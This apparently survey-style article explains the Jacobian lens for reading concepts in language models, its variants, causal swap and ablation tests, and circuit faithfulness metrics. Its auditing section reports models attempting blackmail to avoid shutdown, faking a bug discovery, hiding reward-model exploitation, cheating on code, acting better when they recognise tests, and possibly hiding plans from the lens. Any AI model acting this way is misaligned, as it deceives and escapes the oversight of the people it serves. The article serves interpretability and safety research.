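If a direction has an effect of +2 in one context and −2 in another, the effects average to zero, so the lens omits the direction even though it mattered in both contexts. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" might reverse the effects of many concepts.

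This loss is deliberate, but it means that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues compared the singular values of individual and average Jacobians halfway through four open language models, and those of the average clearly differed from those of the individual Jacobians. They then worked out which directions remain after averaging.

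For a direction $v$ of length 1, the size of its effect in the lens is a product of three numbers:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect on later tokens. *Lag coherence*, $\rho_\tau$, is the share of $a$ that remains after averaging the effects over later tokens within each context. *Context coherence*, $\rho_c$, is the share of that remaining size that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both range from 0 to 1.

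The table gives four directions, with their effects on two later tokens in each of two contexts.

| Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Effect in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3, 1 | −1, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first direction has the smallest effects but contributes the most to the lens. A document's topic might behave like this because it influences many later words in a similar way. Grammatical information such as word type changes with every token, so much of its effect cancels out.

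The formula follows from the definition of an average and holds for any model. It does not determine which concepts in a real language model have large, steady and consistent effects.

It also describes the strongest directions of the matrix, and these are not the J-lens vectors themselves. In terms of the singular vectors of $J_\ell$, the vector for token $c$ is

$$v_{\ell,c} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle u_i, w_c\rangle\, v_i$$

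where $w_c$ is the token's unembedding row. Suppose the two largest singular values are 10 and 1, and the row overlaps with their output directions by 0.05 and 0.9. The contributions are then 0.5 and 0.9, so the J-lens vector points mostly along the weaker one. A concept can therefore have a clear J-lens vector without being among the directions that the averaging favours most.

### Testing the theory

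To test their predictions, Ostrow and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task in which several hidden states move around rings. The tokens reveal these states only some of the time, so the model has to keep track of them in between. The researchers could change each of the three factors separately. A state that persists longer has a larger total effect, one that moves faster around its ring has a less steady effect, and one whose displayed value is sometimes inverted has a less consistent effect.

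The lens generally ranked the states in the predicted order. When only the speed varied, the order was right in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The results for inversion were noisier. A state inverted half the time should have zero context coherence in the mathematically optimal solution, but its context coherence was much higher in the transformer.

The theory fits two earlier findings about Claude. The J-space can be important while containing little of the variance, because variance doesn't appear in the formula. And when Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on one topic while working on something unrelated, the lens displayed the topic, which presumably had a steady influence across tokens. Both explanations came after the results, though, so they are weaker support than a prediction would be. The direct tests so far cover only toy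 models. A better test would measure the three factors for many concepts in a real language model and check whether they predict which concepts the lens finds.

The definitions also differ in which positions they include. Ostrow and colleagues average over later tokens only, whereas the original lens includes the effect on the current position, which can be one of the largest.

Ostrow and colleagues' theory suggests a way to recover some of what averaging hides. If the weights on later tokens alternate between −1 and +1, effects of 2 and −2 add up instead of cancelling. They call the general version an *ω-J-lens* and suggest it for fast-changing information such as syntax. In the toy models, varying the frequency of the weights revealed states that changed at matching speeds.

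### Is the lens a least-squares fit?

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead treat the J-lens as an approximation to the linear prediction of later final-layer activations that has the smallest average squared error. This is based on Charles Stein's theorem that the average slope of a function equals the least-squares slope if its inputs follow a normal distribution.

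The function $f(h) = h^3$ has slope $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the least-squares line passes through both points and has a slope of 1.

Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from normally distributed. A few features have extreme values, and some activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues partly anticipated this by deriving a formula for the resulting error, which they report shrinks in layers closer to the output in Qwen3-8B. Their account may therefore be a fair approximation in late layers, but the lens is most interesting in the middle layers.

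Another problem is that the final activation at a later token depends on the activations at other positions. Suppose "webs" and "spins" both push the model towards "spider" and usually occur together. A least-squares fit that uses only the activation at "webs" will attribute some of the influence of "spins" to it, whereas the derivative measures the effect of changing the activation at "webs" while the one at "spins" stays fixed. The fit and the derivative can differ even when everything is normally distributed. The J-lens's poor next-token predictions also count somewhat against an account that treats it as close to the best linear predictor, although Yan and colleagues mean a predictor of the average of all later activations, not just the next one.

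### Filtering by energy

Separately from the least-squares account, Yan and colleagues propose averaging only over the pairs of positions with the most *energy*, the squared size of the Jacobian between the two positions. They found that a small fraction of pairs held most of the total energy. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, while others involved a few positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. Yan and colleagues regard the remaining pairs as noise.

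Pairs with little energy can still have a noticeable effect on the average. Energy is the sum of the squared contributions, so if ten pairs each contribute 2 and ninety pairs each contribute 0.1, the ninety hold only 2% of the energy but supply 31% of the sum.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with every lens fitted on the same 200 examples. Each score is the number of combinations of layer and position at which the expected concept appears among the top ten words.

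| Pairs kept | Multi-step facts | Other languages | Order of operations | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.58 | 40.07 | 12.82 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% | 15.58 | 38.53 | 12.56 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 16.35 | 48.40 | 17.36 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 15.78 | 47.38 | 18.26 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 13.26 | 31.56 | 11.82 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 13.28 | 33.61 | 12.75 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 16.75 | 30.44 | 6.24 | 15.02 |

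Keeping the top 10–20% raises the average by nearly a fifth, but it doesn't help with multi-step facts, the category that includes the spider prompt. Keeping only the top 1% does worse than not filtering. The best cutoff may well differ in another model.

The last two rows show that removing either the effects on the same position or the effects on other positions lowers the average concept score. This doesn't support the split Yan and colleagues had hoped for, in which effects on the same position would carry next-token predictions and effects on other positions would carry concepts.

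### Changing the backward pass

The R-lens keeps the J-lens's averaging but changes how the derivatives are computed. Its developers suspected that errors build up as backpropagation passes through many layers, which would explain why the J-lens often returns gibberish from early layers. They use RelP's relevance-propagation rules for normalisation and MLPs, but don't change how attention is handled.

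On five prompt sets, the R-lens ranked the expected concept in its top ten more often than the J-lens did, except in the smallest models tested. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it there.

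The R-lens post concludes that early layers clearly contain concepts that a lens can decode into words. The examples support this, but they don't show that the model has already begun computing the answer. "Sushi" and "Japan" are so closely associated that "Japan" might appear at layer 2 in any sentence about sushi. A simple check would be to apply the lens to "The price of sushi is" at the same layer and see whether "Japan" appears. The developers also removed the directions for intermediate concepts from the model, and this experiment is better evidence that the directions matter.

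A J-lens matrix is an average of true derivatives, so it estimates what a small change to an activation would do. The R-lens matrix cannot be interpreted this way, because the R-lens deliberately leaves out some of the change's effects.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey combine relevance propagation with a change to the averaging in their J++ lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe. They sort the activations at each layer into eight clusters and calculate a separate average Jacobian for each cluster. The final matrix is a weighted sum:

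$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The weights are chosen so that the lens finds hidden steps in a set of training questions. For example, the lens should show "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A cluster that produces incoherent words gets a small or negative weight. The finished lens doesn't use the clusters, so using it takes no more computation than using a J-lens.

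A high score is less surprising on questions similar to the training questions. Needing such questions is also a disadvantage compared with the original lens, which needs only ordinary text. There is some evidence that the improvement carries over to other tasks, since the J++ lens helped Petrowitsch and colleagues with one method of finding hidden backdoors, though the results with another were mixed.

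### Do the explanations of the noise agree?

Yan and colleagues attribute the noise to unimportant pairs of positions, while the R-lens developers attribute it to the derivatives themselves. Both explanations could be right, and the J++ lens is based on the assumption that they are.

They disagree more about large Jacobians. If errors can grow as they pass back through the layers, some of the largest Jacobians may be large because of those errors, and an energy filter would keep those Jacobians. The drop in performance at the top 1% is consistent with this, but it could also come from averaging over too few examples. The theory of Ostrow and colleagues gives another reason to doubt the filter, because a pair of positions can have high energy even if its effects reverse from one context to the next. The J++ lens evaluates each cluster by the words it produces instead of using size as a proxy.

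Applying the energy filter to an R-lens would help distinguish between these explanations. If both sources of noise are real and independent, the filter should help about as much as it does with a J-lens. If it helps much less, the low-energy pairs were probably noisy because of errors in the backward pass.

### What the lens can't name or connect

Each J-lens vector corresponds to a single token, so a concept whose name spans several tokens has no vector of its own. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the lens could at best list "Golden" and "Bridge" separately. A concept with no common name may appear only as loosely related words, or not at all.

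The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If a prompt compares the legs of spiders and ants, the list might contain "spider", "ant", "8" and "6", but nothing in it connects the 8 to the spider. The sparse decomposition doesn't connect them either, because it is a sum, and the order of its terms carries no information.

Because the readout is linear up to the final normalisation, it also has the same limits as linear probes. It could have a good vector for "Monday", but it would miss information stored in a nonlinear code, such as the onion representations found in small recurrent networks.

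The lens is also useful only in some layers, which Barez and colleagues put at roughly 38–92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before that, it produces noisy words that are hard to interpret. The R-lens results suggest that part of this early problem comes from how researchers calculate the lens, not from what the activations contain.

Even within that range, some lists make no obvious sense. Researchers can avoid reading meaning into them by writing down the concept they expect before looking, as in the six prompt sets.

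## Testing whether the concepts a Jacobian lens shows are used

To test whether Claude uses a concept that the Jacobian lens lists, researchers can change the concept and check whether the answer changes to match. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports many such experiments, most of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They are strong evidence that some of the concepts the lens lists are steps in Claude's reasoning, and weaker evidence that most of its flexible reasoning depends on such concepts.

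### Swapping one concept for another

A *coordinate swap* exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation $h$. The J-lens vectors for the two concepts, $v_s$ and $v_t$, form the columns of a matrix $V$. Multiplying $h$ by the pseudoinverse of $V$ gives the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, which measure how much of each vector the activation contains after allowing for their overlap. The edited activation is

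$$\tilde h = h + \alpha V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and is normally 1. Everything in $h$ outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 5). The activation contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". After the swap, it contains 0.5 of "spider" and 2 of "ant", which gives (1.7, 1.6, 5). The third entry, which could hold other information the model uses, is still 5.

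This is the swap that changed Claude's answer from "8" to "6", and Gurnee and colleagues made it at every token position of the prompt. One example is weak evidence, because "6" is an obvious second guess for a number of legs, so they tried the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, which require working out an unstated concept and then recalling a fact about it. They picked the replacement concept at random from the same category and counted a success only if the model's top answer was the one that fit the replacement. The swap worked on 54% of prompts in Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and 70% in Opus 4.5. General damage to the activations would rarely produce that specific answer, so these rates are good evidence that the models use the concepts.

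The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, so the concept seems to matter before the model has computed the answer.

Swaps can also change what Claude plans to write. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude normally continues "Prepared to face the coming fight", and at the start of that second line the lens already lists "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so Claude was using the planned rhyme to choose the words before it.

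### One concept, many questions

If a J-lens vector stands for a concept in general, the same swap should work whatever the question is. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In one example, all three answers changed as expected.

Gurnee and colleagues extended the test to 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 put the expected answer first, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials on countries, 34 of 96 on months and animals combined, and none of 48 on number words. The evidence that one vector works for many questions therefore comes mostly from countries.

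Failed swaps are hard to interpret. The researchers found that swaps usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. This is partly because the formula makes the size of the edit depend on the difference between the two concepts' coordinates. If an activation contains 0.1 units of "seven" and none of "four", the swap barely changes the activation, and the answer would stay the same whether or not the model was using those directions.

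A swap could also fail because the model represents the concept in another direction. Gurnee and colleagues consider this possible for numbers, which would fit the finding that several other models represent numbers on a helix. Names that span several tokens cause the same problem. Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't change Claude's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping vectors derived for the whole names changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

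Or the model may not need the concept, because it could have memorised a direct association between the clue and the answer, like the direct path from Dallas to Austin in the attribution graph.

Doubling the strength made 25 of the failed swaps succeed, which suggests that some had failed because they were too weak. But in the spider example, a double-strength swap would leave −1 units of "spider" and 3.5 of "ant". The model may never produce such an activation on its own, so these extra successes are weaker evidence about its normal reasoning.

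### Splitting a concept into two parts

A successful swap doesn't show that J-lens vectors are special, because some other direction for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept representations without using the lens. For "China", they averaged activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

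They split each representation into a *J-space part*, the closest match they could build from 25 J-lens vectors, and a *remainder*. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
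| Remainder, with the original concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

*Clamping* resets coordinates to their values from an unedited run, so that the swap can't change them. Clamping removed most of the remainder's effect, so the researchers conclude that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space part in later layers.

A test in which Claude had to think of an item from a category and then name it gave a similar result. Swapping the J-space part put the replacement among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. With clamping, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

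### Does the test favour lens directions?

The lens picks out its vectors by their effect on the model's words, so we would expect them to affect the output more than other directions of the same size. In the naming test, the researchers rescaled every edit to the same size, even though the J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance and was originally about a quarter as long as the remainder.

This rescaling could exaggerate the difference. Suppose the J-space part raises a logit by 4 per unit of length and the remainder raises it by 1. At equal lengths, the J-space part looks four times as important. At their natural lengths of 0.27 and 1, the two parts contribute almost equally, at 1.1 and 1.

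There are two good replies to this objection. First, in a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues injected a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an implanted thought. Injecting the remainder produced few reports of the concept even at several times the strength, which makes up for much of the difference in length. Second, the vector for "France" is defined by its effect on saying "France", which doesn't explain why swapping it changes the answer from "Paris" to "Beijing".

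The second reply works better for single words than for the J-space parts, each of which combines 25 vectors. If the 25 vectors for China include the one for "Beijing", swapping them inserts the answer as well as the concept. The researchers could rule this out by excluding the vectors for possible answers from the J-space part.

Comparing the J-lens with the logit lens is fairer in one respect, because both sets of vectors are chosen for their connection to words. On multi-step prompts, removing J-lens vectors changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's vectors for the same concepts. J-lens swaps also succeeded more often in all three Claude models. These results are a reason to prefer the J-lens to the logit lens, but they don't measure how much of the model's reasoning uses directions that no lens would find.

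Activation patching can provide evidence that doesn't depend on lens directions. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order across the layers of Opus 4.5. Patching showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

### Does clamping assume its conclusion?

Clamping has no effect unless the swap would have changed the clamped coordinates, so the drop from 28% to 6% shows that swapping the remainder changed those coordinates and that the change helped redirect the answer. But J-lens vectors overlap with many other directions, so holding about 26 of them fixed also holds parts of those directions fixed. The drop therefore doesn't show that the swap redirects the answer only through the J-space. A good control would clamp the same number of equally influential directions that represent something unrelated.

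The naming test is much less convincing because the clamped concept is also the word Claude is supposed to say. Gurnee and colleagues clamped the concept's coordinates at every layer, including the last ones, where a word's J-lens vector is close to the direction that directly raises that word's logit. If those coordinates can't rise, the model can hardly say the word, so the drop to zero was almost guaranteed. The two-hop test is more informative because the clamped concept is different from the answer.

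### Tasks that survive a swap

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space in the same way. In the Spanish passages described earlier, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answers about the language but not the language in which it continued the text. Claude gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the local word for "hello", and "Franc" instead of "Peseta" as the currency before the euro. But it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages.

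Claude still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the tokens of the question. Claude could still attend to the unedited Spanish passage and copy its language from there.

They ran a similar test on line lengths, this time making the swap at every position. Claude saw text with a fixed line width and received one of three tasks. The swap replaced every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties.

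| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break at about the right place | Same line break |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

An exact replacement would have given 66 instead of 65. Otherwise the results are as expected if Claude uses the J-space to answer questions about the count, and they held up across 11 passages.

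The unchanged line break isn't very informative by itself, because no numbers appeared in the lens during that task and the swap had almost nothing to exchange. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could move line breaks by editing the curve of character counts. Given both results, Claude probably uses the count in that form to break lines and also represents it in the J-space when a question requires it.

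Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive *automatic* and those that fail *flexible*, by analogy with human habits and deliberate thought. They also suggest defining "automatic" in a language model as independent of the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. Testing that claim requires a way to classify tasks beforehand, and they acknowledge that they don't have one for arbitrary tasks.

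### Removing the strongest lens directions

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and removed the activation's projection onto each of them. They skipped vectors for words among the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid directly blocking the answer. They compared light, medium and heavy versions of this edit, which covered different ranges of layers.

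The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-hop prompts from almost perfect to almost zero. It had much less effect on next-token predictions in ordinary text. The researchers also tested 14 tasks:

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
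| Falls well below an unedited Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
| Depends on how the model answers | School maths, which was much more robust when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

They interpret the maths result as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

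The table also suggests a simpler explanation, because most of the tasks that survive the ablation involve choosing or copying an answer, while most of those that fail require the model to produce one. Factual recall survives in multiple-choice questions but fails in open trivia questions. The ablation spares only likely *next* words, so it may remove words that the model represents in advance for use later in a translation or a poem.

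That can't be the whole explanation. The model fails badly on two-hop questions even though they need only a short answer, and writing out the steps of a maths problem makes it more robust despite requiring much more text. It would be useful to test whether accuracy recovers when the two-hop questions are multiple choice.

The researchers also ran a control that removed random directions over the medium range of layers. This can show whether removing arbitrary directions disrupts the model, but it is a weak test. In an activation with 4,000 entries, ten random directions contain only about 0.25% of the squared length on average, so removing them changes little unless the control also matches the size of the edit. Even at equal size, random directions have less effect because the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly. Removing equally influential directions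 from outside the J-space would be a stronger control.

Tasks that survive are ambiguous too, because later components may compensate for what the ablation removes.

### The global workspace interpretation

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain consciousness. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work mostly in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in Claude, since the model can report its contents, reason with them and use them for many tasks. They don't claim that Claude has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experiences.

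Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on its paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also raised several objections to drafts of the paper, and Anthropic responded with new experiments.

| Point raised | New experiment | Result |
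|---|---|---|
| Information should enter a workspace all at once or not at all | Blend the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions | Early layers follow the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model, activations settle on one country |
| The J-space seems to hold 25 concepts, while human working memory holds three or four | Read lists of unrelated words | About six words are present across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer |
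| Different contents should compete | Keep a topic in mind while doing silent arithmetic | The arithmetic answer reaches the top five in 72% of trials instead of 95% |
| Conscious control should be able to override an automatic response | Imply a concept, remove its vector in the early J-space layers, then ask Claude to name it or to avoid naming it | Naming is mostly unaffected, but failures to avoid the concept rise about fivefold |

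The first result also holds outside the J-space, where the rest of the activation settles on one country only slightly later and less sharply. The weekday circle in Llama had similar stable regions, so this may be a general property of middle layers.

Dehaene and Naccache still see important differences from the brain. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through feedback loops, which a transformer doesn't have within a single forward pass. They note that the model feeds its own output back in as new tokens, which may partly make up for the missing loops.

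The invited commentaries appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced so far. But they remain very uncertain whether the models have subjective experiences, and they question parts of the argument for a workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, concludes that the results do not show whether the models have such experiences.

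*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a more ordinary reason to expect much of this. A model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass has to store the intermediate result, 7. Layers pass information through the residual stream, so the 7 must be stored there, as a direction if the linear representation hypothesis holds. Any model that reasons in steps would then have some sort of working memory.

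This argument explains why a lens can find intermediate results, but not why one vector for a country works for several questions, or why the line length appears in the J-space only when a question requires it. Those findings are the best reason to take the workspace comparison seriously, though they come from only a few concepts and tasks.

### Auditing models with the lens

The lens may be most useful for finding what a model is considering but not saying. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a well-known test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "black", the first fragment of "blackmail". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial.

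To see whether this recognition affected Claude's behaviour, they removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Claude wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180.

The fall to 3% is not very surprising, because the ablation makes it harder for Claude to use that kind of vocabulary. The blackmail attempts are more informative. They suggest a model can behave better in a test partly because it recognises the test, which would make the test a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Removing 28 unrelated but equally influential directions would help rule out a general loss of caution as the cause. Even after the ablation, Claude declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, often for ethical reasons.

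The lens also showed signs of misbehaviour in tests of Opus 4.6. In one case, the model failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. Before the model's text mentioned any deception, the lens listed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug.

The researchers then examined two models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, and to exploit those biases while hiding this from users. The Jacobian lens listed "reward" or "bias" at the start of this model's responses, even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". It listed neither word for a normally trained model, and the logit lens found neither in the misbehaving one.

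The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On a harmless request for a function that checks credit card numbers, the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". However, these words were already common after the model trained on documents *about* cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect the content of those documents rather than what the model was disposed to do.

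Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to investigate why a new training method worked. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested its honesty without interruptions. After training, the lens listed more words such as "ethical" and "truth". They removed the directions for these words to see whether the improvement in honesty depended on them. Scores in the table range from 0 (most honest) to 1 (least honest).

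| | Admitting to a fabricated bug | Resisting instructions to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

For fabricated bugs, the removal eliminated most of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged. This is some of the best evidence that lens concepts influence behaviour, because the original model serves as a control. The result for deception is weaker because the removal made both models less honest, so the gap between them narrowed only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement in honesty must depend on something else.

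Other researchers have since applied these tools to collusion between AI agents, in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, as well as to hidden backdoors.

### Why a clean readout doesn't show that a model is safe

If an auditor finds no suspicious words in the lens, it may be the wrong tool for the behaviour they are checking for. Claude breaks lines in the right place without any numbers appearing in the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass it in the same way. A plan may also not appear clearly if its main concept has no single-token name. For these reasons, they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

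Models also have some control over what the lens lists. Claude was less likely to represent a topic in the J-space when the prompt described it as irrelevant than when the prompt only mentioned it. Nobody has shown that a model can use this control to hide a plan, but an auditor can't rule it out.

Suspicious words in the lens can also be misleading. On some tasks, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the lens almost as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it. When the researchers asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, while a probe on the rest of the activation still indicated that the code was not Python. A word like "fraud" could appear because the model is reading about fraud, suspects it or intends to commit it.

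A clean readout can be misleading, as the model trained to cheat on coding tasks shows. The researchers describe it as broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning, but on prompts unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of deception at any stage of training. An auditor who tested only those prompts would have found nothing wrong. The researchers consider the result consistent with misalignment that is specific to coding.

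## Measuring whether an attribution is faithful

Swapping one concept for another tests a single hypothesis about a model. Attribution methods score hundreds or thousands of components at once, so researchers test the whole ranking. They keep the highest-scoring components, replace the values of the rest, and check whether the model still favors its original answer. The result depends heavily on the replacement values, and researchers can also train a method to do well on the test.

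### Keeping the top components or removing them

For the webs prompt, with the honey prompt as the source of replacements, the procedure is:

1. Rank the components by their attribution scores.
2. Choose a fraction to keep, such as the top 5%.
3. Run the webs prompt, but overwrite the activation of every other component with its activation from the honey prompt.
4. Record the logit for "8" minus the logit for "6".
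5. Repeat for other fractions and plot the results.

This tests whether the top components are *sufficient* for the answer. To test whether they are *necessary*, researchers overwrite the top 5% and leave the rest unchanged. If the ranking is good, the curve for the first test rises quickly as the fraction grows, and the curve for the second falls quickly.

As with single patches, a set of components can pass one test and fail the other if some components can substitute for each other or work only in combination.

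### Turning the curve into a score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, standardised the sufficiency test. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four open models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, so all methods face the same replacements. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

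$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component overwritten. A circuit that does no better than $\varnothing$ scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

Suppose the full model prefers "8" by 4 and the fully overwritten model prefers "6" by 4. Of the four components, A raises the difference by 6, B raises it by 4, C has no effect, and D lowers it by 2.

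| Components kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A, B | 6 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| All four | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better:

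$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the fraction kept. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.94, and doing the same with the distances gives a CMD of 0.31. Ranking D before C lowers the CPR to 0.88, which is worse, and the CMD to 0.25, which is better. A ranking gets a higher CPR by leaving out components that work against the answer, even though they are part of what the model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining its full algorithm.

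CMD can also penalise a method for ranking components correctly. Suppose C raises the difference by 3 and D lowers it by 5. Ranking the components by effect size puts D second and gives a CMD of 0.50, but leaving D until last gives a better score of 0.41. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects to CMD for this reason and reports it only in an appendix, whereas *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD when it compares RelP with integrated gradients. Readers therefore often can't compare results across papers.

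In practice, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. The last two sizes, 50% and 100%, span half the range over which the area is computed. A random ranking typically has a faithfulness near 0 at 50% and exactly 1 at 100%, so it gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Circuits smaller than a tenth of the model, the ones a person might be able to understand, cover only a tenth of the range.

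Arora and colleagues therefore added a third score, *compactness*. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer to the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

The benchmark's second track tests claims about where a model represents concepts. For example, a researcher might claim that certain coordinates of an activation hold the carried 1 in "17+25=". If so, replacing their values with those from "30+47=", which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search located such concepts best, and that sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activation's ordinary entries.

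### Choices that change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that circuit scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of how researchers replaced activations. They concluded that a score reflects those choices as well as the circuit, because the replacement determines what the circuit has to do. For example, if researchers replace activations with zeros instead of activations from the honey prompt, a circuit for the webs prompt also has to recognise that the answer should be a number.

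The 2025 benchmark made methods easier to compare by fixing the counterfactual prompts and averaging over circuit sizes, so researchers no longer pick one convenient size. Scores still depend on the replacement, as the benchmark's results for attribution patching on edges show. The first three columns are CMD scores, where lower is better.

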